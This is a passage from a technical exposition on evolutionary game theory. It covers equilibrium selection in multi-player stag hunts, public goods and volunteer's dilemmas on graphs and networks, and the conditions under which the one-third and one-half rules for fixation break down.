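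The stable mixture matters more when selection is stronger relative to drift. Chalub and Souza show that it can then stop A from taking over even after A has crossed the barrier. They call this an evolutionary blockage. In the dam with two contributors, for example, if Nw is large, a lineage of contributors that gets past 8% tends to settle at about half the population, and defectors are far more likely than contributors to take over from there. If the stable mixture comes before the barrier, as in Venkateswaran and Gokhale's game, it can instead help A by holding it at a moderate share, from which it can cross the barrier by chance.

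### Where the economists' criteria part

With two players, rare mistakes, slight uncertainty about payoffs and Harsanyi and Selten's reasoning all select the risk-dominant strategy. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that in larger groups these three approaches do not all select the same strategy.

In a stag hunt, m hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 1 if all the others do too, and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses hare gets v, between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. This is the group dilemma again, with G = 1 − v and L = v. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, so a criterion for choosing between them must specify how large v has to be before people settle for hare.

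Kim (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games*, extended equilibrium selection to groups of more than two. If groups form at random and players choose best replies, it still takes more mistakes to leave the strategy with the larger basin. Stag is therefore selected if x* < 1/2, which means v < (1/2)^(m−1). Under the same condition, stag is the best reply when each partner independently plays stag with probability 1/2. Maruta and Okada (2009), in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*, study players who come from separate populations. Their result for the strategy with the larger basin also requires that basin to be deep enough.

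Van Damme and Carlsson give each hunter a slightly inaccurate estimate of v. As with two players, the reasoning starts from extreme estimates and works inwards to a cutoff. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff expects those with lower estimates to hunt stag and those with higher ones to hunt hare. This hunter's error is equally likely to have any rank among the m errors, so the number of others hunting stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1. The chance that all of them hunt stag is 1/m, so the hunters choose stag if v < 1/m. For any payoffs, the same belief leads players to choose A if Σ (a_j − b_j) > 0, which is also the condition for ρ_A > ρ_B in the Moran process.

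**Harsanyi and Selten.** Their procedure starts with an outside observer, who supposes that each hunter expects the others either all to hunt stag or all to hunt hare. The probability that a hunter gives to "all stag" could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and differs independently from one hunter to the next. A hunter chooses stag if this probability is above v, so the observer expects each hunter to choose stag with probability 1 − v. Harsanyi and Selten take that forecast as everyone's starting belief about everyone else. The chance that all m − 1 partners hunt stag is then (1 − v)^(m−1), and stag is the better reply if v is below it. (This is only their criterion of risk dominance. Their complete theory ranks payoff dominance above it and would choose the stag in any case.)

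The highest value of a hare at which each criterion still selects the stag is as follows:

| Hunters m | Counting mistakes | Uncertain payoffs, and long run in the Moran process | Harsanyi and Selten | Favoured to invade in the Moran process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

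The dilemma with G = 2.3 and L = 1 corresponds to three hunters and a hare worth 0.30. Mistake counting selects defection, because in a population of 100 it takes about 55 mistakes to leave defection and about 45 to leave reciprocity. Uncertain payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, and logit choice all select reciprocity. Logit choice compares the areas under D(x) instead of the widths of the basins of attraction.

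The usual order of the evolutionary rules also reverses as groups grow. Being favoured to invade is a stricter requirement than having the larger basin when two or three hunt together, but a weaker one when five or more do. When m = 10, a lone stag hunter among hare hunters is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if a hare is worth less than 0.018, while mistake counting predicts stag hunting only below 0.002.

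Harsanyi and Selten's criterion is not always the most favorable to cooperation. If the payoff from hunting stag is instead the share of the group that hunts it, each additional hunter adds the same amount. With three hunters, mistake counting and uncertain payoffs then both select the stag up to a hare value of 0.67, while Harsanyi and Selten's criterion selects it only up to 0.60. The first two methods always agree when D(x) is a straight line, as it is here.

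Frankel (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games*, explains the disagreement by showing that seven selection theories share one form. In each, people act as if choosing the best reply to a fixed belief about how many others will take part. Nobody need actually hold this belief, which only sets how much weight each possible turnout gets. Under mistake counting, each partner independently has an even chance of taking part, so in large groups almost all the weight falls on turnouts near one half. Under uncertain payoffs, every turnout gets equal weight, which Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call a "diffuse" belief. With two players, each of these beliefs gives the only partner an even chance of playing A. Harsanyi and Selten's belief does not fit the pattern in larger groups, because it changes with v.

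Which belief is appropriate depends on what people are unsure about. In their main result, Van Damme and Carlsson assume that all the hunters estimate the same hare value, so each worries about what the others have seen, and about what the others think that others have seen. They contrast this with a forest in which each hunter independently has a small probability of meeting an unusually tempting hare. Hunting stag unless such a hare appears is then an equilibrium if v is at most the probability that none of the other hunters meets one. With ten hunters and a 1% chance each, an ordinary hare can be worth up to 0.91, compared with 0.10 when the hunters are unsure about a common value. But hunting hare is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't determine which of the two the hunters will choose.

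## Group games on graphs and networks

In the previous section, groups formed at random. On a network, people mostly form groups with their neighbours, and modellers represent this in two main ways. In the simpler one, each individual plays a single game with all k neighbours and gets no other payoff, so a group has m = k + 1 members. In the other, each individual organises a game with its neighbours and also joins the games they organise. It plays k + 1 games in overlapping groups, some of which include its neighbours' neighbours.

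### One coefficient for each group composition

With two players, a single structure coefficient σ summed up the effect of the population on long-run success. The same proof works for groups. Swapping the labels A and B turns a_j into b_(m−1−j), so the payoffs affect the outcome only through the differences a_j − b_(m−1−j). Each difference compares an A-player who has j partners of its own type with a B-player who also has j partners of its own type. Selection favours A in the long run when

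Σ_j σ_j (a_j − b_(m−1−j)) > 0,

where j runs from 0 to m − 1. For m = 2 this is σ_1(a − d) + σ_0(b − c) > 0, and dividing by σ_0 leaves the familiar σ. In a larger group the same division leaves m − 1 coefficients, the number that Wu and colleagues found.

If none of the coefficients is negative, they can be scaled to add up to 1 and treated like the probabilities of having j = 0, 1, 2 or more partners of one's own type. In a large well-mixed population, they all equal 1/m. On a graph, more of the weight falls on larger j because offspring settle next to their parents.

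### Groups of three on a cycle

In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) calculated the coefficients for death–birth updating with one group per individual. Their result is exact for the cycle, where everyone has two neighbours and plays in a group of three.

The descendants of one A-mutant on a cycle form an unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two edges. There are two cases at each edge:

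- The first B-player outside the block dies. The rivals for its place are an A-player with one neighbour of each type, who earns a_1, and a B-player with two B-neighbours, who earns b_0.
- The last A-player in the block dies. The rivals are an A-player with two A-neighbours, who earns a_2, and a B-player with one neighbour of each type, who earns b_1.

Both deaths are equally likely, so the block tends to grow when

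a_1 + a_2 > b_0 + b_1.

The scaled coefficients are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1/2. A player is surrounded by the other type only when the block consists of one individual or fills all but one place, so a_0 − b_2 has a small weight of 1/[2(N − 2)] on a cycle of N individuals.

The balance at the edges of the block is the same for almost every block length. On a large cycle, the inequality therefore also determines whether selection favours a single A-mutant taking over the population, and the conditions for invasion and long-run success are the same for every game.

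The calculation for overlapping groups is similar, but each player now adds up payoffs from three games. The condition becomes

a_0 + 2a_1 + 3a_2 > b_2 + 2b_1 + 3b_0.

*Multi-player games on the cycle* (2012) uses this kind of arrangement, in which every string of neighbouring players forms a group.

In one public goods game, everyone in a group of three receives the benefit if at least two members contribute. If strategy A is to contribute, then a_0 = −cost, a_1 = a_2 = benefit − cost, b_0 = b_1 = 0 and b_2 = benefit. With one group per individual, the condition is 2 × (benefit − cost) > 0, so the benefit only has to exceed the cost. The benefit has to exceed 1.5 times the cost with overlapping groups, and 3 times the cost in a well-mixed population. For large populations, the table adds the cases in which one contributor is enough and in which all three must contribute.

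| Contributors needed out of three | Well-mixed, long run: benefit/cost above | Cycle, overlapping groups | Cycle, one group each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The cycle helps cooperation most when two contributors are needed, because this favours contributors at the edge of a block over the defectors next to them. When each player has one group, made up of itself and its two neighbours, the last contributor and the defector next to it each have one contributing neighbour. The contributor's own contribution brings its group up to two, which is enough to produce the good, but the defector's group stays at one. The defector would get the good without contributing if one contributor were enough, and the last contributor would get nothing for its contribution if all three were needed.

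When groups overlap, the defector at the edge benefits from a game that its neighbour organises, in which two of the three members contribute. Peña and colleagues show that, for every game in which players do better when more of their partners cooperate, cooperation is harder with overlapping groups than when each player has only one group. In a population of 100, the three thresholds for the two-contributor good are 3.06, 1.52 and 1.01.

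### Graphs with three or more neighbours

For k ≥ 3, Peña and colleagues combined pair approximation with a diffusion approximation, as in the two-player theory. The general formula is long and hard to interpret. For three neighbours, and so groups of four, it gives these weights:

| Partners of one's own type | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large graph, k = 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
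| Large well-mixed population | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With this weighting, a player has on average (k + 1)/2 partners of its own type on the graph and k/2 in the well-mixed population, or 2 and 1.5 when k = 3. If the group game is just a collection of pairwise games, only this average matters, and the condition reduces to the two-player rule with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

In other games the whole distribution matters. For a public good in groups of four, the well-mixed threshold is always 4, the group size. On the graph it is 3.2 if the good requires one contributor or all four, but only 1.45 if it requires two or three. With two required, for example, a contributor needs one contributing partner, which has a total weight of 0.95, while a defector needs two, which has a weight of 0.26. The threshold is the inverse of the difference, 1/0.69, or 1.45. In the well-mixed population, the weights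 are 0.75 and 0.5, which gives a threshold of 4.

The case of one contributor is the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that someone else volunteer. Here the advantage of the graph almost disappears as the number of neighbours grows:

| Neighbours k | Graph: benefit/cost above | Well-mixed: benefit/cost above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 5 |
| 6 | 6.72 | 7 |
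| 8 | 8.82 | 9 |

The required benefit is much lower if volunteers split the cost. On a large cycle, the benefit has to exceed only 5/6 of the full cost, compared with 11/6 in a well-mixed population. A benefit smaller than the full cost can be enough on the cycle because a volunteer usually has another volunteer next to it.

### Which games gain from structure

Peña and colleagues call a game a cooperation game if a player never does worse when one more partner plays A. In such a game, a_j − b_(m−1−j) never falls as j rises, because the A-player has more cooperating partners and the B-player it is compared with has fewer. Moving weight from small j to large j therefore cannot lower the sum. A graph moves weight in this direction. For k = 3, the weights are lower than those in a well-mixed population for zero and one partner of one's own type, and higher for two and three.

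So if selection favours A in the long run in a well-mixed population, it also does so on the graph. Peña and colleagues proved this for cycles of more than three individuals and used their approximate coefficients to check it numerically for large graphs with 3 to 100 neighbours per individual.

In two-player games, the network with the larger σ is always better for cooperation, but in group games, which network is better can depend on the game. If the three weights in some population were 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, instead of the cycle's 0, 1/2 and 1/2, cooperation would require a benefit of 1.5 times the cost in both the volunteer's dilemma and the game where the good requires two contributors. That is less than the 2 required on the cycle for the volunteer's dilemma, but more than the 1 required there for the two-contributor good.

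Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, found this kind of conflict between the cycle and a population divided into an intermediate number of groups that occasionally split. They suggest ranking such structures by the share of all cooperation games in which each one favours cooperation. In a large well-mixed population, this share is 3/5 for pairs and falls towards 1/2 as groups grow. But many of these games involve no sacrifice, so the ranking gives little information about cooperation that does.

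### Where simulations disagree

To test the approximation, Peña and colleagues simulated volunteer's dilemmas, with and without shared costs, in populations of 100 and 500. They set w = 0.01 and estimated each fixation probability from ten million runs. The predictions agreed well with the results on cycles and random regular graphs, but on lattices, and on rings where everyone has four or more neighbours, cooperation needed a higher benefit than predicted.

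On rings and lattices with six or more neighbours, cooperation in the volunteer's dilemma without cost sharing was harder to establish than in a well-mixed population. Pair approximation had predicted a slight advantage for these graphs, with a threshold of 6.72 rather than 7 for six neighbours, but it ignores the many triangles they contain.

The simpler theory for strategies that differ only slightly, such as contributing with probability 0.50 or 0.51, also fails to predict this reversal. It requires only one coefficient for groups of any size, and it predicts that graphs help in every cooperation game as long as N > k + 1. But the simulated players either always volunteered or never did, and when strategies differ this much, the shape of the payoffs matters.

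### When invasion and long-run success differ

The results for k ≥ 3 so far compare ρ_A with ρ_B. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for both ρ_A > ρ_B and ρ_A > 1/N. In its model, each individual belongs to a fixed number of groups of the same size, and the groups need not be centred on any individual. The method extends pair approximation by tracking the composition of whole groups instead of pairs.

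The next table applies their formulas to the same public good, for large populations in which everyone belongs to two groups of three.

| Contributors needed out of three | Well-mixed: to invade | Well-mixed: long run | Two groups each: to invade | Two groups each: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.53 | 2.09 |

Population structure narrows the gap between the conditions for invasion and long-run success but does not remove it. As in a well-mixed population, invasion is easier than long-run success if one contributor is enough, and harder if everyone must contribute.

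Sheng and colleagues note that the two conditions coincide for additive games, in which each contribution changes every member's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The donation game is additive, and so is a public good that grows in proportion to the number of contributors. A group game made up of pairwise contests between tit-for-tat and defection is not, because the one-third and one-half rules already differ for each pair. The predictions for invasion agreed with simulations of donation and public goods games that used just under 100 individuals and two million runs per setting.

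### Different kinds of tie

People treat some contacts differently from others. Su, Zhou and Wang (2019), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, let payoffs depend on which neighbours cooperate as well as on how many. Ties come in different kinds, and each individual has a fixed number of each. There is one structure coefficient for every combination of the numbers of A-neighbours on each kind of tie, so three ties of one kind and one of another give 4 × 2 = 8 coefficients. Each equals the coefficient without edge diversity for the same total number of A-neighbours, multiplied by the probability that they are spread over the ties in that way.

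Su and colleagues find that when people play a different pairwise game over each kind of tie, the average game determines long-run success. For donation games, the average benefit must exceed k times the average cost. The same averaging works for separate group games of equal size. Averaging also means that strengthening some ties, by playing more often over them, leaves the threshold unchanged. Allen and colleagues found that strong ties helped cooperation a great deal, but in their model strategies were also more likely to spread along strong ties.

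Averaging fails when the kinds of tie depend on each other. Army ants retrieving prey need workers for different subtasks, and in the model a group succeeds only if someone cooperates on each of two tasks. Suppose that everyone has 40 neighbours and the benefit does not grow with further cooperators. Su and colleagues' formula gives these thresholds:

| Task requirement | Benefit/cost must exceed |
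|---|---|
| Any two cooperators | about 24 |
| One for each task, 1 neighbour shares the player's task | about 2 |
| One for each task, 39 neighbours share the player's task | about 39 |

Division of labour helps only when few neighbours share a player's task. If just one of a player's 40 neighbours shares its task, a defector can benefit only if that neighbour cooperates. A cooperator does its own task and needs only one of the remaining 39 neighbours to do the other task. If 39 neighbours share the cooperator's task, it depends on a single neighbour to do the other one.

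The earlier preprint, *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (2018), also contains the condition for invasion. With one kind of tie, the weights in this condition fall from k + 1 when no neighbour plays A to 1 when all neighbours play A, as they do in a well-mixed population with groups of k + 1. On a graph, the weights apply to payoff differences modified by the graph, much as the one-third rule on graphs applies to a transformed matrix.

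### More than two strategies

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends the theory to any number of strategies in overlapping groups. Its replicator equation is for an infinite population, so it describes how the strategies' average shares change and which states are stable, but not the probability that one strategy takes over.

The main example adds punishment to a one-round game in which contributions to a common pot are multiplied by some factor and then shared by everyone. A third strategy contributes and also pays to fine each defector in the group. In a well-mixed population, defection has a basin of attraction however large the fine, because rare punishers must pay to punish nearly everyone. On a graph, punishers cluster, and a large enough fine removes this basin. With four neighbours per player, a multiplication factor of 3, a contribution of 1 and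 a cost of 0.7 per defector punished, the fine must exceed about 4.6 under pairwise comparison. Defectors then die out, leaving punishers and ordinary contributors.

A small fine of 0.7 has the opposite effect, giving defection a larger basin of attraction on the graph than in the well-mixed population. If punishers instead pay a fixed 0.7 into a common fund, and defectors pay a single fine when at least one of their partners is a punisher, the critical fine is 2.75. Above it, the population cycles as punishers replace defectors, contributors who don't pay into the fund replace punishers, and defectors replace those contributors.

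### Public goods on any network

In all these graphs, everyone has the same number of neighbours or groups. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, removed this restriction for the ordinary public goods game without punishment. Each individual organises a group with its neighbours and receives the average payoff from all the groups it belongs to. They derived the factor by which contributions must be multiplied for ρ_A to exceed 1/N under weak selection. Since the game is additive, this is also the condition for long-run success.

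The calculation uses the coalescence times of pairs, as in the two-player theory. Wang and colleagues explain that pairs are enough because payoffs are linear in the number of contributors. Nonlinear games can require coalescence times for larger sets of individuals, and Sheng and colleagues say this makes exact calculation infeasible for groups of four or more.

Group games can give very different results from pairwise games. On a star, cooperation never succeeds in the donation game, but Wang and Su find that a factor above 4 is enough for it to succeed in the public goods game under death–birth updating, whatever the size of the star.

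1. As in the donation game, selection acts only when the hub dies and the outer individuals compete for its place. Each of them belongs to two groups, its own pair with the hub and the hub's large group.
2. In the large group, all the rivals receive the same share of the pot, so it cancels out.
3. In its own pair, a contributor gets back half of its multiplied contribution, and no rival shares in it. It pays the cost twice, once in each group. It therefore earns more than a defector when factor/2 > 2.

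Wang and Su call this mechanism self-reciprocity through group separation. A contributor gets back part of what it gives, but this helps only if its rivals belong to different groups. On a complete graph everyone shares the same groups, so defectors always earn more, and no factor is large enough to favor cooperation.

On a large star, an outer individual also starts to benefit from its own contributions at a factor of almost exactly 4. At that factor, the half of its multiplied contribution that it gets back from the small group covers the cost of contributing to both groups, and its share from the large group is negligible. The star therefore lets individually profitable behaviour spread, but does not make outer individuals contribute at a loss. The complete graph prevents such profitable behaviour from spreading even when the factor exceeds the population size.

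Under death–birth updating, joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold multiplication factor for cooperation to 1.82, although an outer individual needs a factor of about 4 to recover its contribution. On a large square lattice with eight neighbours per individual, the threshold is about 5.79, but individuals recover their contributions only above 9. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold on a large regular graph with k neighbours per individual is k + 1, which is also where contributing becomes profitable.

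Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals. Public goods games can support cooperation on every one except the complete graphs, under all three update rules they tested. In the donation game, 52% of the networks cannot support cooperation under death–birth updating, and none can under the other two rules. But groups in these networks have at most eight members, so when the multiplication factor exceeds 8, contributors get back more than they put in, whatever the group. Wang and Su call any threshold for this factor up to 30 relaxed, a range that includes many games without a social dilemma.

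Wang and Su's model was tested on small-world networks of 100 individuals with four neighbours on average. Under death–birth updating, the threshold for cooperation rises as random rewiring breaks up triangles, so clustering helps cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, clustering has little effect. In Peña and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, cooperation in the volunteer's dilemma was harder on highly clustered graphs. The two models differ in both the game and the groups. In Wang and Su's model, players share groups with their neighbours' neighbours, who are also their rivals under death–birth updating.

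The thresholds are high on real networks. Wang and Su calculated them for alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, working preferences among 29 Australian pupils, a Florida food web and contacts among 17 barn swallows. Depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs are averaged or added up, the required factor was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average number of neighbours. For the tribes, who have 7.25 neighbours on average, it was between about 13 and 17. In a typical group of eight, a contribution returns its full value to the contributor at a factor of 8, so selection favours cooperation on this network only at a higher factor than self-interest requires.

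## Where the rules stop holding

Both rules come from models with two strategies, a fixed population size, moderate family sizes and weak selection. The one-third rule depends on nearly all of these assumptions, while the one-half rule depends on fewer.

### Very large families

The one-third rule also holds under pairwise comparison. Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret showed in 2007 that it holds for every process in which lines of descent merge two at a time (the domain of Kingman's coalescent), according to *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010). Like Lessard's proof for groups, their result does not cover populations with very large families.

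Lessard found in 2007 that the condition for cooperation to invade becomes stricter when family sizes are highly skewed, with a few parents producing most of the offspring. Some marine animals reproduce this way, and ideas can spread similarly, from one person to thousands. In the Moran process, a successful lineage passes through every number from 1 to N, so cooperators meet each other along the way. With huge families, cooperators can go from one individual to half the population in a single step, skipping many of the stages at which they would have met. In the extreme case, one parent's offspring replace the whole population, and a lone cooperative mutant takes over or disappears without meeting another cooperator.

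A short calculation gives the new threshold. In one reproductive event, let p_2 be the probability that two given lines out of three merge while the third stays separate, and p_3 the probability that all three merge. Without selection, the share x of A ends at 1 with probability 1/N and at 0 otherwise, so the averages of x² and x³ both rise from almost nothing to 1/N. Per event, the average of x² rises by (p_2 + p_3)x(1 − x), and that of x³ by 3p_2 x²(1 − x) + p_3 x(1 − x)(1 + x). Let T be the expected total of x(1 − x) over the whole invasion, and U that of x²(1 − x). Then

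(p_2 + p_3)T = 1/N and 3p_2 U + p_3(T + U) = 1/N,

so U/T = p_2/(3p_2 + p_3).

Selection acts in proportion to x(1 − x), so U/T is the average share of A, weighted by the strength of selection. This is the highest barrier that A can overcome. It is 1/3 if three lines never merge at once, and lower if they do. Suppose each event draws one parent according to fitness, and its offspring replace a share ψ of the population. Then p_2 = ψ²(1 − ψ) and p_3 = ψ³, so U/T = (1 − ψ)/(3 − 2ψ).

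| Share replaced by one family | Barrier must be below | Rounds for tit-for-tat to invade |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 7.5 |

The one-half rule does not change. If A's invasion depends on its advantage when its average share is y, then by symmetry B's invasion depends on the advantage when A's share is 1 − y. Comparing the two invasions means averaging A's advantage at these two shares. If the advantage is linear in A's share, this average equals the advantage at a share of 1/2, whatever y is.

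### Populations that change in size

Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, let the population size vary and let payoffs raise the variance of offspring numbers as well as the mean. Variance is a handicap, because a type that happens to have many offspring also enlarges the population, so its share rises by less than it falls after an equally large shortfall. Suppose that the variance rises by δ for each unit by which payoffs raise the mean. Under weak selection, the effect of a payoff advantage is then multiplied by

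1 − δ/(carrying capacity),

where the carrying capacity is the population size that the environment can sustain.

With ordinary Poisson births, δ is 1 and the correction is negligible except in very small populations. If δ exceeds the carrying capacity, the factor is negative and selection favours the type with the lower payoff. Cooperators in a donation game then do better than they would under neutral drift, and a coordination game becomes one where both strategies can coexist.

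This requires an extreme variance. In one setting, the carrying capacity is 200 and half the population cooperates at the start. If δ = 300 but the births that do not depend on payoffs have Poisson variance, the formula gives cooperation a 0.53 chance of taking over. If the variance of all births is 300 times the mean, the chance is only 0.5002, because drift is then much stronger than selection.

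The one-third rule can also fail when a population grows steadily. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) uses simulations to compare a mutant with a neutral one in a population of the initial size. In a growing population, stronger selection can raise the mutant's chance of taking over even if its barrier is 1/3 or higher.

### Stronger selection

Pairwise comparison makes the effect of selection intensity easy to calculate. Two random individuals compare payoffs, and one copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w × difference)), where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own. A fall in the number of A-players is then e^(−w(F_i − G_i)) times as likely as a rise, and the products in the formula for ρ_A become sums in an exponent:

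1/ρ_A = 1 + Σ_j e^(−w × (A's payoff advantage, added up from 1 to j A-players)).

Take the four-round game, with a = 12, b = 3, c = 8 and d = 4, in a population of 100. The barrier is 1/5, so the one-third rule says that tit-for-tat is favoured to invade. With i tit-for-tat players, their payoff advantage is (5i − 108)/99, and adding this up from 1 to j gives

1/ρ_A = 1 + Σ_j e^(w × j(105.5 − 2.5j)/99),

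where j runs from 1 to 99. If w = 0, every term is 1, the total is 100, and ρ_A = 1/100. Otherwise the exponents are positive up to j = 42, with a peak of 11.2w at j = 21, and then fall to −142w at j = 99.

When w is very small, each term is about 1 plus its exponent, so only the average exponent matters. That average is about −30w, which brings the total below 100 and raises ρ_A above 1/100. As w grows, the positive exponents produce large terms, while the negative ones can only shrink terms toward zero. At w = 0.2, the largest term is about 9.5 and the total is 233. The early disadvantage now outweighs the later advantage, however large the later advantage is.

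| Selection intensity w | ρ_A (neutral: 0.01) | ρ_A/ρ_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0103 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0124 | 4.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.0139 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 0.0133 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.0098 | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 | 0.0043 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 7 × 10^30 |

A single tit-for-tat mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant until w is just under 0.1, and less likely after that. But it is never less likely to take over than a lone defector among tit-for-tat players. The last term of the series, e^(−142w), equals ρ_B/ρ_A. Its exponent is the earlier weak-selection approximation to log(ρ_B/ρ_A), which is exact under pairwise comparison. Changing w cannot change the exponent's sign, so the one-half rule, in its form for a population of N, holds at every selection intensity.

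It also holds for any other copying rule in which a larger payoff difference always makes copying the better player more likely. Each state with i A-players can be paired with the state that has N − i, and A's advantages in the two states add up to the same amount for every i. If that amount is positive, A's advantage in one state is larger than any disadvantage in the other, so each pair favours A.

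In a large population, the sum for ρ_A turns into an integral. For tit-for-tat against always-defect, where d − b = 1, the condition for invasion becomes

∫ e^(Nw(x − x²/(2x*))) dx < 1,

with x running from 0 to 1. Solving it for x* gives the highest barrier that still allows invasion at each value of Nw:

| Nw | Barrier must be below | Rounds for tit-for-tat to invade |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.333 | 3 |
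| 1 | 0.32 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.155 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.090 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 53 |

The four-round game passes until Nw reaches about 12. In this example, the one-third rule is therefore a fair approximation up to an Nw of about 1 and badly wrong at 50.

For other games, the threshold depends on the product of Nw and a − b − c + d, where the second factor measures how steeply A's advantage rises with its share. Chalub and Souza call the barrier at which ρ_A = 1/N the critical frequency. Their plot for a population of 10,000 puts it at about 0.03 when the product is 10,000 and about 0.0035 when the product is a million. In the limit the threshold is zero, and a strategy that is stable in an infinite population is also stable in a finite one, as *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes for strong selection.

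### Which limit comes first

The one-third rule, as usually stated, involves two limits, a large population and weak selection, and their order matters. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) defines the two orders precisely for the Moran process.

If w goes to zero first, a statement has to hold for every sufficiently large N once w is below some threshold, which may depend on N. A population of a million may need a much smaller w than a population of a thousand, so Nw can stay as small as necessary. If N goes to infinity first, the statement has to hold for every sufficiently small w once N is above some threshold, which may depend on w. Nw then grows without limit, even though selection is weak.

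Leaving out ties, the conditions are:

| | w → 0 first | N → ∞ first |
|---|---|---|
| A is favoured to invade | a + 2b > c + 2d | b > d and a + b > c + d |
| A is favoured in the long run | a + b > c + d | a + b > c + d |

The one-third rule holds only in the first column. In a coordination game b is less than d, so if N goes to infinity first, selection never favours invasion by a lone A-mutant, however low the barrier. The one-half rule is the same in both columns.

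In the four-round game, ρ_A is about 1/N + w/3 in the first order of limits and practically zero in the second. The first result applies to smaller populations and the second to larger ones. Based on the integral above, the change occurs at a population of about 12,000 when w = 0.001 and about 120,000 when w = 0.0001.

The order of the limits does not always affect whether a mutant is favoured. If a mutant's fitness is 1 + s whatever the others do, Sample and Allen find that its chance of taking over is about 1/N + s/2 in one order and s in the other. In both orders, it is favoured over a neutral mutant whenever s is positive. The conditions differ only when fitness depends on how common a strategy is.

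Sample and Allen point out that these orders are two extremes among infinitely many ways to combine the limits. Chalub and Souza sort the possibilities by whether Nw vanishes, approaches a positive value, or grows without limit as N increases. They argue that much of the literature confuses weak selection with the first case, which the one-third rule requires.

### The other one-half law

Chalub and Souza also describe a "near one-half law", which is not the one-half rule. It concerns games such as Hawk–Dove, in which each strategy does better when rare. There is no barrier in these games. In an infinite population, A settles at a stable share of

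(b − d)/[(b − d) + (c − a)].

In a finite population one type eventually takes over by chance, but if Nw is large, the population first stays near the stable mixture for so long that its starting share usually no longer affects the outcome. To leave the mixture, the population must move by chance against selection to all-A or all-B, and the shorter route is far more likely. Under the law, A therefore almost certainly takes over if its stable share is above 1/2, and B does if it is below. Both types have a real chance only when that share is very near 1/2.

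A's chance of taking over changes sharply around a stable share of 50%. In one of Chalub and Souza's examples, the population is 1,000 and the difference in log fitness is 0.1 times the gap between A's stable share and its current share. Their formula gives A a 50% chance of taking over when its stable share is exactly 50%, but only about a 0.8% chance when its stable share is 45%.

In the earlier Hawk–Dove example, where hawks earn −3.5 against each other and 3 against doves, the stable share of hawks is 0.3. A large population under this kind of selection almost always ends up with only doves, even if it starts with 90% hawks.

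Both the rule and the law come from the inequality a + b > c + d. When it holds, and so favours A, the unstable barrier in a coordination game lies below 1/2, while the stable share of A in a Hawk–Dove game lies above 1/2. The rule compares two invasions over the long run, whereas the law predicts the outcome of a single contest from almost any starting point.

The one-third rule has a counterpart here too. In a Hawk–Dove game, selection favours a lone A-mutant taking over when A's stable share is above 1/3 if w goes to zero first, but the share has to be at least 1/2 if N goes to infinity first. With a stable share of 0.4, selection favours takeover when Nw is small. When Nw is large, the mutant's descendants may well reach 40% of the population, but they almost never get from there to 100%.

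### From payoff to fitness

The models also need a function that turns payoffs into offspring or copying. Wu and colleagues show that most choices of this function lead to the same result under weak selection. If fitness is a smooth function of w times the payoff, only its slope at zero affects ρ_A to first order. A steeper slope has the same effect as a larger w, so the one-third rule still holds. The same is true for functions that turn payoff differences into copying probabilities.

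The rule fails if the slope at zero is zero. One of their examples is copying with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w × difference)³)), under which people practically ignore small payoff differences but respond to large ones. A's payoff advantage then enters the condition for invasion as its cube:

∫ (1 − x)(x − x*)³ dx > 0.

This is positive if x* is below about 0.377, so tit-for-tat needs 2.83 rounds instead of 3. Cubing gives more weight to the large advantage that tit-for-tat has once it is common. The one-half rule still holds, because this copying rule always favours the strategy with the higher payoff.

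In the Moran process, both rules change if fitness is, for example, 1 + (w × payoff)³, because the comparison is then between the cubes of the two payoffs and doesn't depend only on the difference between the payoffs. In a large population under weak selection, tit-for-tat is favoured to invade above about 2.54 rounds and in the long run above about 2.24. These thresholds depend on the payoffs used, and adding a large amount to all four would move them back towards 3 and 2.5.

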